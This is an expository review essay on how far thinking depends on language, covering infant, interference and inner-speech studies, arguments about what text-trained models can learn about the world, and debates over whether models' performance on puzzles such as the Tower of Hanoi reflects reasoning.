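Another way to find out how much thinking depends on language is to test children who have not learned one yet. In 2018, Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants aged 12 and 19 months two objects, such as a dinosaur and a flower, whose tops looked the same. A screen hid both, and a cup scooped up one so that only its top was visible. Then the dinosaur came into view beside the cup, which meant that the flower must be inside. Infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold a dinosaur, and their pupils widened at the moment when they could first have worked out what was in the cup.

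Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey gave children the four-cup task that Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues later gave to monkeys. In this task, one cup is shown to be empty, so its partner must contain a prize. Children aged three to five tended to choose the partner, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. Kean and colleagues note that children have trouble with more complicated inferences of this type at even later ages.

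The monkeys passed without any words, so the abilities this task requires cannot depend on language, including words such as "or" and "not". Kean and colleagues suggest that young children may fail because they cannot yet manage the task's other demands, such as keeping four cups in mind. The infants' success does not establish that they reason in this way, because an infant might notice only that the dinosaur cannot be in two places, and expect something else in the cup, without representing the two possibilities as alternatives. Cesana-Arlotti (2023), in *The reemergence of the language-of-thought hypothesis*, calls for research into which logical elements thought starts with and how they develop.

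Infants can form expectations, estimate quantities and probably rule things out before they speak. Nobody has found that they grasp the exact number seven, and it is unclear whether they understand that others can hold false beliefs. This roughly fits the view of Lupyan and colleagues that nonlinguistic experience should be enough for the kinds of intelligence found in other animals.

### Faster learning with names

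Children with and without language differ in many other ways, but experiments on adults let researchers change one thing at a time. In 2007, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked people to learn which of two kinds of alien to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, everyone found out whether they had been right. Some also saw or heard a name for that kind of alien, either "leebish" or "grecious". The names added no information, because the feedback already revealed which kind it was, but people who got the names learned faster. Learning where each kind lived, which was equally redundant, did not help.

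In 2020, Martin Zettersten and Lupyan varied the features instead of the categories. In seven experiments, people learned to sort colours or shapes into categories. The categories had the same structure, but some depended on features that are easy to name in English, such as red, and others on features that are not, such as a colour between pink and purple. People learned faster and more accurately when the features were easy to name. Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that a short name helps learners form a hypothesis, because "it's the red ones" is easier to keep in mind and test than "it's the ones that are sort of pinkish purple".

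A familiar word also affects people differently from other cues to the same thing. Pierce Edmiston and Lupyan found in 2015 that people recognised a picture of a dog faster after hearing "dog" than after hearing a bark. A bark comes from a particular dog, large or small, whereas the word applies to any dog. Lupyan and colleagues think that representing dogs in this more general way is important for drawing inferences about them.

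These are fairly small effects on simple tasks, and people without the names still learned the categories. The experiments are good evidence that words help, but don't show that anyone needs them. Work with infants also makes it less clear what the "name" contributes. Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Sandra Waxman found that infants of three and four months form categories more readily while listening to speech than to tones, but that lemur calls help them just as speech does. At that age, the sound must help in some simpler way than by naming the category. By six months, lemur calls no longer help.

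### Tasks that keep the language system busy

If people use words while they think, they should do worse at a task when they have to use words for something else. Verbal interference studies test this by having participants do a task while repeating speech or remembering a string of digits. But doing any two things at once is hard. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* compares this to driving while on the telephone, which can impair drivers as much as alcohol does.

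Suppose that people sort 95% of objects correctly with nothing else to do, 80% while repeating words, and 90% while tapping a rhythm. Repeating words costs 15 points and tapping costs 5. The extra 10 points might reflect a need for language, but they might also arise because repeating words takes more effort than tapping. Kean and colleagues therefore set the following conditions for an interference study:

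1. It includes a nonverbal interference task that is as difficult as the verbal one when people do each by itself.
2. The verbal task disrupts the task of interest reliably more than the nonverbal one does.
3. The nonverbal task reliably disrupts some other task, so it is not just too easy to interfere with anything.

They add that the verbal task must occupy the right part of the language system. Repeating syllables mostly engages areas that plan and recognise speech sounds, whereas most theories of verbal thinking concern words and grammar. Both sides agree that the control task must be well matched. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us*, which Lupyan co-wrote with Lynn Perry, says that a study reveals little about language unless its interference tasks differ only in their "verbality".

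Two famous results have not held up under better controls. Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers reported in 2007 that adults failed a false-belief task while repeating speech but not while tapping. When James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe made the interference tasks more equal in difficulty, both disrupted performance similarly. In the coloured-wall experiment, Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found in 2008 that a spatial task kept people from using the wall at least as much as repeating speech did, and that neither task had this effect in a larger room. These findings remove much of the support for Carruthers's proposal that people need sentences to combine the two cues.

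Other effects have held up better. In a 2009 study by Lupyan, people had to find the odd one out in a set. Remembering digits while doing this made it harder when the answer depended on a single feature, such as colour or size, but not when it depended on broader associations. Remembering the positions of dots did not have the same effect. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and its speakers distinguish two shades faster if they fall on different sides of that boundary. They lose this advantage while rehearsing digits, but not while remembering a spatial pattern. Both results are consistent with people using words, provided that the verbal and spatial tasks were equally demanding.

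The best-controlled evidence comes from studies of number. When verbal interference kept English speakers from counting, they made errors like those the Pirahã made on similar tasks. In a follow-up, the researchers adjusted the difficulty of the verbal and nonverbal interference for each participant, and only the verbal kind had this effect. That result meets the most important of Kean and colleagues' conditions. But someone who silently repeats "seven" may be using the word only to store a quantity, much as they might use a tally on paper, so the result does not show that people calculate in sentences.

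Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 interference studies in a 2022 article. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember and categorise things that have ready names, remind themselves what they should be doing, and do mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with understanding other minds or with reasoning about fine visual detail. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* reports that researchers use a wide variety of tasks to block silent speech and have no straightforward way to choose among them.

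### Inner speech

The silent language that these studies try to block is called inner speech. *Thought and Language* (1934), by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, gives the classic account of how it develops. Children first use speech with other people. From about three they also talk aloud to themselves while they play or solve problems, and over the following years this talk becomes shorter, more fragmentary and finally silent.

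Jean Piaget saw young children's habit of talking to themselves as a sign that they do not yet take a listener into account, and he expected it simply to fade. Vygotsky tested whether this talk was useful by adding obstacles, such as withholding a pencil that a child needed for a drawing. The children then talked to themselves almost twice as much, often about how to get round the problem. They did so less when they were among children who could not understand them, which suggests that the habit had grown out of conversation. Vygotsky held that thought and speech have separate origins and begin to join at around age two, and he did not think that all thought is inner speech.

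Adults differ greatly in how much inner speech they notice. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 students a device that beeped at random moments and had them note what was in their minds just before each beep. The students reported inner speech for about a quarter of the beeps overall, but some reported none and one reported it for three quarters.

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging from pictures whether two names rhymed, as "sock" and "clock" do. They were no worse at switching between arithmetic tasks, although verbal interference studies had suggested that people use silent reminders for this. Categories also affected how quickly they compared pictures in the usual way.

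The result fits a modest role for inner speech, because the differences appeared in tasks about words. But people may have other ways to do what inner speech does. Some participants said they kept track of the current task by tapping a different finger for each one. The study also relied on self-reports, and someone might use words without noticing it. Still, it does rule out the view that normal adult thinking requires constant, conscious talking to oneself.

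### Whether separate brain systems rule out a causal role

Lupyan and colleagues accept that language and reasoning occupy separate brain areas in adults, but argue that this does not make reasoning independent of language. They think the highly specialised processing of sounds and grammar becomes separate as people gain expertise. They compare reasoning to vision, which nobody considers linguistic. In a 2013 experiment, Lupyan and Emily Ward showed a picture to one eye while flashing patterns at the other, which normally keeps people from seeing the picture. People were better at detecting the picture if they first heard a word that named it, such as "pumpkin". A word can therefore influence a system that is separate from the language network.

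Kean and colleagues, who include Fedorenko, reply that this kind of influence is compatible with their view. They argue that learning a concept through language does not mean that one thinks in language, just as learning it from pictures does not mean that one thinks with the visual system.

Each side is right about the limits of the other's evidence. Scans show which brain areas are active during a task, but not how the person became able to do it. Studies of homesigners examine that development, but they don't reveal the medium in which adults use the resulting abilities. Comparing people who lost language late with people who never had one is more informative than either kind of study alone.

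| Ability | Adults who lost much of their language | People who grew up with little language |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers above three | Three men with severe agrammatism could calculate in digits | Homesigners without number words matched a third of sets exactly |
| Other people's false beliefs | Several patients reasoned correctly | Homesigners did worse than signers and speakers |
| Combining a wall's colour with a room's shape | Five people with aphasia could do it | A deaf boy with few spatial words did very poorly |

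We would expect this pattern if language helps to build an ability that can later work without it. The groups are tiny and the tasks were not identical, so the table cannot show how large language's contribution is. The three men in the first row still had digits, which are symbols though not words, and they had presumably learned to use them with the help of language.

The scans count against one part of Lupyan and colleagues' position, that language also helps during a task. If people relied heavily on words to solve pattern problems, the language network should respond to hard problems much more than it does. Words could still help briefly or occasionally, and there is better evidence that they help with tasks such as remembering an exact quantity.

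Lupyan and colleagues also suggest that the two systems become separate through experience, which predicts that they overlap more in young children. Kelly Hiersche and colleagues scanned children aged almost three to nine in 2024 and found that the language network already responded to speech but not to the difficulty of a spatial memory task. Even the youngest of these children had been learning language for nearly three years, so the systems could have separated earlier.

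Part of the dispute comes from how each side describes the other. Lupyan and colleagues write that Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson give language a "strictly communicative" role, but those three used the word "primarily" in their paper's title. Fedorenko and Gibson also co-wrote the 2008 Pirahã study, which describes number words as a "cognitive technology" for tracking exact quantities.

Researchers still disagree about whether language is special. Kean and colleagues describe it as a powerful way to compress information, but say that nobody knows whether it is better for this purpose than other tools, such as diagrams. The mental abacus suggests that language has comparable alternatives, at least for arithmetic. Children in several Asian countries learn to calculate by imagining the beads of an abacus, and verbal interference disrupts experienced users less than it disrupts people who calculate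 in the usual way. But teachers explain the abacus in words, and no comparable tool can be used for relatives, promises, diseases and the past in addition to numbers. Lupyan and colleagues' case for language depends largely on the breadth of subjects it covers.

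## What a model can learn about the world from text

The breadth of language also matters for machines, because a text model's training data describes relatives, promises, diseases and the past. Unlike a child, the model has no direct experience of any of them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much such a model can learn about the world, and about whether it can learn anything from text that it could not learn from other data.

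### Predictions that depend on facts

Suppose a language model has to continue this text: "Ann has the red ball, and Ben and Cal have white ones. Ann and Ben swap balls. Ben and Cal swap balls. Ann and Ben swap balls. The red ball is now with". The first swap gives the red ball to Ben, the second gives it to Cal, and the third leaves it there, so the next word should be "Cal". Word frequency doesn't help predict this, because Cal's name occurs least often in the text.

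Suppose the training data contains many such puzzles, and each name is the answer a third of the time. A model that ignores the swaps can do no better than give each name a probability of 1/3, so its average error is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. A model that followed the ball and gave the right name a probability of 0.99 would have an error of about 0.01. Memorising the answers would not reduce the error that far, because three possible starting positions and three possible swaps at each step make 3 × 3²⁰, or about 10.5 billion, different puzzles with 20 swaps. Following the ball only requires keeping track of which of three people has it.

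Lupyan and colleagues make this point with a line from social media, that ChatGPT does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token. But training doesn't reward a model for doing more than prediction requires, and a shortcut is often enough. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added altered versions of the questions so that particular words no longer gave the answers away.

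Xie and Alanwar found a similar shortcut in robots that follow written instructions. When the robot could identify the task only from the instruction, it completed the right task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout had been enough to identify the task, it never carried out the instructed one. So a model may learn about the world because that improves its predictions, but good predictions alone do not prove that it has done so.

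### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however good its predictions become. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and messaging each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

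The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one, because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. When a bear then attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

The argument rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. The relation pairs the words "Open the window!", for example, with the speaker's wish for a particular window to be open. Text supplies only the expressions. Bender and Koller compare this to training a system on English text and many unrelated photographs, with nothing to connect the word "dog" to any picture, then asking it how many dogs in a new photograph are jumping.

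Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help the octopus, because people constantly have new things to say and it would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a learner doesn't have to memorise replies. A system that follows the red ball can solve puzzles it has never seen. The octopus also overheard only two people chatting, whereas language models train on engineering manuals and advice about bears. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", but today's chatbots give usable advice.

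Bender and Koller could reply that a model can give usable advice without understanding it. They make a similar argument about translation. They accept that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on matched translations. But they suggest this might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, their claim is mostly about how to define "meaning". Others define it differently. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for example, hold that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text.

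*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument more exact. It considers learners that can find out from text whether two expressions have the same value. Such a learner can come to behave as if it knew the meanings if every expression has one fixed value, as "3 + 4" does, but the task can become impossible for any computer program if values change with context, as the value of "x + 4" does. This is an obstacle for learning English, which is full of words whose meaning depends on context, such as "here" and "she". But a proof that no method works for every possible language of this kind does not show that a model will fail on ordinary English.

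Bender and Koller also limit the octopus argument to systems trained only to predict text. They grant that a model might learn some meaning from photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or examples that people have labelled. Developers now also train chatbots using people's judgements, programs that check answers, and usually pictures, so the argument may not cover them.

### What people don't write down

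Another objection is that people leave out whatever they expect readers to know. Hardly anyone writes that a banana is yellow, but people do mention green ones. Some smaller language models answer "green" when researchers ask what colour a banana is. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, since how often people mention a dog's legs is a poor guide to how many it has.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A cyclist can keep a bicycle upright without being able to explain how, and a transcript leaves out most of what a voice conveys about mood. Text provides far less data than vision does. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets.

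The banana problem is solvable. GPT-4, a much larger model, gives the color of aardvarks as "brown" and that of axolotls, a kind of salamander, as "pink". With enough text, somebody will have stated even an obvious fact, or something that implies it. Bodily skill is a harder case, because a model could learn every written fact about cycling and still have no practice in correcting a wobble. The 10¹⁵ bytes are a smaller advantage than they seem, because most of them record details that don't affect anything a person needs to work out.

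### Text as a compressed record

This is central to Rothschild's case for language. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes roughly 200 bits to store on a computer. Fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million bits, 60,000 times as many. The video also shows the thief's coat and the light on the pavement, which seldom matter if the question is how the owner will get home. A system that predicts video has to work out which features matter before it can reason about them. In text, the writer has already picked out many of those features.

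He thinks this explains a pattern in the history of AI. Networks trained without language have learned to recognise faces and play Go, but each does one sort of thing. In his view, only systems trained on language reason fairly well across many subjects. Language is compact, like chess notation, but it can be used to discuss far more than chess.

Lupyan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from vocabulary. Since words pick out categories that earlier speakers found useful, a language model that learns to predict text learns a compressed model of the world as people see it. They include causes in what it learns, although many researchers thought a system could not learn causes by passive observation. This is less surprising for text, because so much of it describes what happened when somebody intervened, so a reader can learn that a drug lowers fevers without giving it to anyone.

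Rothschild points out that a language model learns a language and a vast amount of information expressed in it at the same time, so its success does not show which of the two contributes more. This qualification matters for people too. Models also read several orders of magnitude more words than any person, so although they show what language can do for a learner, they do not show what it does for a child.

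### Whether thought needs the senses

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) sets out the argument that language models cannot think, whatever they learn from text, because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. Chalmers disputes that thought requires senses by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything. It might begin with simple sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and eventually prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and none of this reasoning seems to require senses.

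Some psychologists hold that every concept is partly made of sensory representations, which would make a pure thinker, one without senses, impossible. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for concepts such as red, but not for concepts such as two. Even if all human concepts were partly sensory, that would not rule out other kinds of thinker whose concepts are not.

He accepts that a pure thinker would miss a lot. It could not fully grasp red, pain or loudness, and probably could not fully grasp what it is to walk. It also could not think about Barack Obama, because it has no connection to him. Being able to read would solve this last problem, because a being that reads "Obama is from Hawaii" receives a name whose use traces back, through other speakers, to Obama himself. People think about Aristotle in much the same way. The octopus therefore seems less ignorant of coconuts, because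 coconuts partly caused A's messages about them.

This argument concerns what is possible, and it will not persuade someone who finds a pure thinker inconceivable. Chalmers does not claim that language models think, and he sets aside the objection that they lack communicative intent, which is a large part of Bender and Koller's case. He also mentions some practical evidence that versions of GPT-4 with and without image training scored about the same on law exams and similar tests. But these exams consist mostly of text, so they are a poor test of whether image training helps.

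### Colour without sight

Colour is a good test because people can perceive it only by sight. People born blind can feel a banana's shape but must learn its colour from what others tell them. They generally know that orange is more like red than like blue, but they agree less with sighted people about the colours of particular objects. In one study all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did.

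Blind people know more than memorised facts. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours helps one object in each pair do its job, but doesn't help the other or gets in its way. They also asked a version of GPT-4 trained only on text the same questions.

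All three groups gave more colours to objects like the fairy-tale book. The table shows how closely their rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The middle column averages individual participants' results, and the last column compares group averages.

| Comparison | Number of colours, all objects | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
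| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker wanted. One said that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an object's appearance from its purpose. GPT-4 may do this too, or it may draw on the many descriptions in its training data. Neither its answers nor its explanations show which. It wrote of instruction manuals that "Most I've seen usually have a base color", though it had never seen one. It also gave scrapbooking tape a far higher number of colours than either group of people did.

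Other experiments test whether models represent the relations between colours correctly. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the activations that text-trained models produce for colour words with a map of how similar the colours look to people. The two partly matched. Counts of which words occur together also partly matched the map, but language models matched it better. Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, extended this to hearing and taste by asking models how similar two sounds or flavours are. They compare the task to reconstructing how an extinct alien species perceived the world from an archive of its writing.

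In these studies, models learn a set of relations from text. Someone who knows only the distances between towns can draw an accurate map of them, but cannot tell which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Similarly, a model could learn that red is close to orange and far from green without learning how red looks. This gap may be easy to close, though. Someone who also knows the true positions of three towns that are not in a line can work out where all the others are. Chalmers describes experiments in which text-trained models needed only brief further training before researchers could use them to guide physical actions.

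*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses such findings to answer the octopus argument. Networks trained on text, images or sound arrange concepts in similar ways, which is good evidence that text carries some information about the world. But Bender and Koller had already granted that models learn which words are similar, and they called this only a weak reflection of meaning.

Blind people are also an imperfect comparison for a model, because they touch things and talk to people who share their surroundings. They seem to rely more on language than sighted people do. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (2024) found that having many related words in the language sped up recognition of a word more for blind participants than for sighted ones. Even so, some of their judgments differ from those of sighted people. Both groups agree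 that elephants are larger than cows, but in a study cited in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

### Boards and maps inside a network

A more direct test is to look inside a model for a representation of the situation it is making predictions about. Rothschild cites two such studies as evidence that models build models of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained a second, much simpler network, called a probe, to tell from the first network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty.

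The probe was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. It was wrong on about 26% when given activations from an untrained network, so it was not just working out the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues also changed the activations to match a slightly different board, and the network began predicting moves that were legal on that board. This result is more important because it shows that the network used the information. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that an even simpler probe works if it classifies squares by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent.

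The Othello studies show what prediction can produce, but they are not evidence about English in particular, because lists of moves are not a natural language. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied language models. They found that a simple formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations for its name, even for places they had not used to fit the formula. But writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a rough map could be a by-product of word statistics. The finding also does not show that the model uses the map when someone asks for directions.

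Other results show that such knowledge can be patchy. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It almost always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that do not exist, and it performed badly when detours were needed. In 2025, they trained another model on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but did not recover Newton's law of gravity when trained further to predict the forces between the bodies. Both models were small and learned from a single kind of data, so a leading language model might do better. Still, they show that a system can predict accurately without finding the simple rule behind the data.

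### Formal competence first, functional competence later

Mahowald and colleagues proposed that language models mastered the rules of language well before they could reliably use language to reason or to talk about the world. They called this second ability functional competence. They described it as "spotty" in the models and noted that it often depended on special training or on connecting the model to other software. They suspected that a humanlike model would need separate mechanisms for knowing the rules of language and for using it, as the human brain has.

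Lupyan and colleagues think the performance of these models does not support the distinction. They agree that a model probably uses different mechanisms to match a verb to its noun and to diagnose a patient, because the tasks make different demands. But they argue that this does not make the diagnosis independent of language, since the model learned medicine from text. That is a fair point about training data, but Mahowald and colleagues were mainly describing what models could do and which mechanisms might do it. Grammar may also have appeared before the other skills simply because it is easier to learn.

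The 2025 study *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* looked for the division between formal and functional mechanisms in several models by finding the parts each model used for particular tasks. The parts used for formal tasks overlapped little with those used for functional tasks, but the parts used for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so the study found no clear equivalent of the brain's language network. However, the parts used for one formal task performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which suggests that formal tasks share some mechanisms.

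The functional gap has narrowed a lot. In 2024 Rothschild listed logic, mathematics and following a long argument among the models' weak points. Two years later a model earned full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. Developers achieved this partly by training models on problems with checkable answers, which fits the view that text prediction alone was not enough. But text prediction still matters. Lupyan and colleagues note that developers can teach a model a task such as summarising a document with relatively few examples, but only if the model is large enough and has already learned to predict text.

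Progress has been more uneven on tasks that require a system to connect words with what it sees. When Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed, the models took some account of which was more reliable, but not enough, and many answers just copied the text.

### Training with and without language

The success of language models does not show that language is special as training data, because text is also plentiful, easy to process and the focus of most of the investment. Lupyan and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question by training some networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then comparing them on tasks that involve no words. They predict that networks without language could match the intelligence of other animals, but would struggle with making analogies, understanding people's beliefs and learning as wide a range of skills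 as people do.

A fair comparison of learning from video and learning from text would need networks of the same design and size, trained with the same amount of computation. One could learn from videos of a million events, without speech or visible writing, and another from written descriptions of the same events. If the second did better, the reason might be language, or only that the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out what mattered. A third network could therefore learn from equally short records in a code that is not a language, such as lists of objects and their positions. If it did as well as the network trained on descriptions, compression would explain the advantage, whether achieved through English or another code.

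Existing comparisons answer only part of this question. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) tested the components of a system that combined vision and language. A language model that worked from descriptions, and kept its stored knowledge and reasoning, recovered most of the full system's performance at learning to classify images. This shows how much language can contribute, but the study did not train a network without language.

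Vision researchers have come closer to comparing models with matched training. In 2025 David Fan and colleagues trained some networks on images with captions and others on the same images alone. At large enough scale, the networks trained without captions were just as useful for answering questions about pictures. However, the researchers attached a language model to read the questions and write the answers, so the comparison tested only how well networks can learn to see without language.

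In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. Their results are the most direct challenge to Rothschild, who wrote in 2024 that no network learned intuitive physics just from watching videos. V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the missing part, which it has learned to compute, rather than every pixel. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object vanishes behind a screen, and measured which clip it predicted worse. Infants are tested in much the same way, by measuring how long they look. On one standard set, V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time, while networks that predicted pixels and language models that could take in video were closer to chance.

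So a network can form abstractions, at least about objects, without getting them from words. V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video and, after about 62 hours of robot recordings, could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects. It still needed a language model to answer questions about videos. Rothschild added a note in May 2026 saying that such systems deserve discussion but would not change his basic argument. By his test, a system trained without language would have to reason well about causes, numbers and other agents together. V-JEPA's results mainly concern causes, in the form of simple physics, which animals can also reason about without language.

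## Whether performance on reasoning tasks shows reasoning

Unlike V-JEPA, language models answer questions about numbers, causes and other people, and they now score well on tests of all three. But a system can reach a right answer in several ways. For example, a question might ask how much change Ann gets from a £20 note if she buys four pens at £3 each. A model might answer £8 because the same question appeared in its training data, which is recall. It might match a pattern, such as subtracting whenever a question mentions change. Or it might reason, which means deriving the answer from the facts in the question by steps that would lead to a different answer if the relevant facts were different.

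### Changing the question

If a model reasons, its answer should depend only on the relevant details of the question. If Ann pays £20 for four pens at £3 each, her change is £8. The answer should change to £5 if she buys five pens, but stay the same if she is renamed Omar or two of the pens are blue. A question with forty purchases should take more steps but no new method. A completely new question is the most direct test of whether the model is recalling an answer, though it is hard to be sure that the training data contained nothing like it.

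Models have failed each of these tests at some point. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics questions, and the models they tested generally scored lower when the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant details lowered scores more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

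Irrelevant details mislead people too, so a mistake like this doesn't prove that a system never reasons. Differences between what models and people find hard are more informative. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on those from 2024, but models did worse. One explanation is that the models' training data included the older questions.

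### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles because they could lengthen a puzzle without changing its rules and check every move with a program.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
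| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

To solve the Tower of Hanoi with n discs, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so eight discs take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

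The team mainly compared models that write out a chain of thought with similar models that do not, such as two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models without a chain of thought did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but the written steps helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs (31 moves) but began to fail at about eight. Most models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs.

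Two other results seemed to count against the models. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote fewer steps, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the question included a complete method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

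*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The Apple team had mistakenly counted models as failing when they did not solve these puzzles. Lawsen also calculated that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers could not fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disc answer takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc answer about 82,000. The revised version of the Apple paper leaves out the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs.

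Neither correction explains the main result, because the models also failed at solvable puzzles that were short enough to fit within the limit. Lawsen accepts that they collapsed well before reaching it, and suggests they stopped early to save space. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But in the 255-move puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, so in those cases the models were making mistakes, not merely abbreviating.

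Long answers also multiply small errors. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability

p^T

For p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, this is about 37%. A model could therefore follow the right method throughout and still fail most long puzzles. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. A model that made a mistake once every 40 moves, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but Claude almost always solved it. Its errors must have become more frequent as the number of discs grew.

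Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This program is a standard exercise for students, so the models might have recalled it. The Apple team gave this as a reason for not letting models use programs.

The experiment shows that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing down every move. That would also explain why instructions didn't help, since a solver who is given the method still has to carry it out. Most people would make a mistake if they had to dictate 255 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason. The failures on River Crossing are harder to explain this way, because three pairs need only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger versions are rare on the web, so the models had seen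 few examples. If so, the models relied on familiarity more than a good reasoner should.

Later work has mostly removed the difficulty with length. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Their software gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, this shows only that a model can carry out a very long procedure if software divides up the work. Models now also work much longer on a single problem. In one run, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude spent a day and a half on an unsolved problem in number theory. It produced 31 million tokens, nearly 500 times the Apple limit, while coordinating about 60 subordinate agents.

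### Problems without a known answer

That run began when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. After a first run failed, employees told it to "believe in yourself". According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

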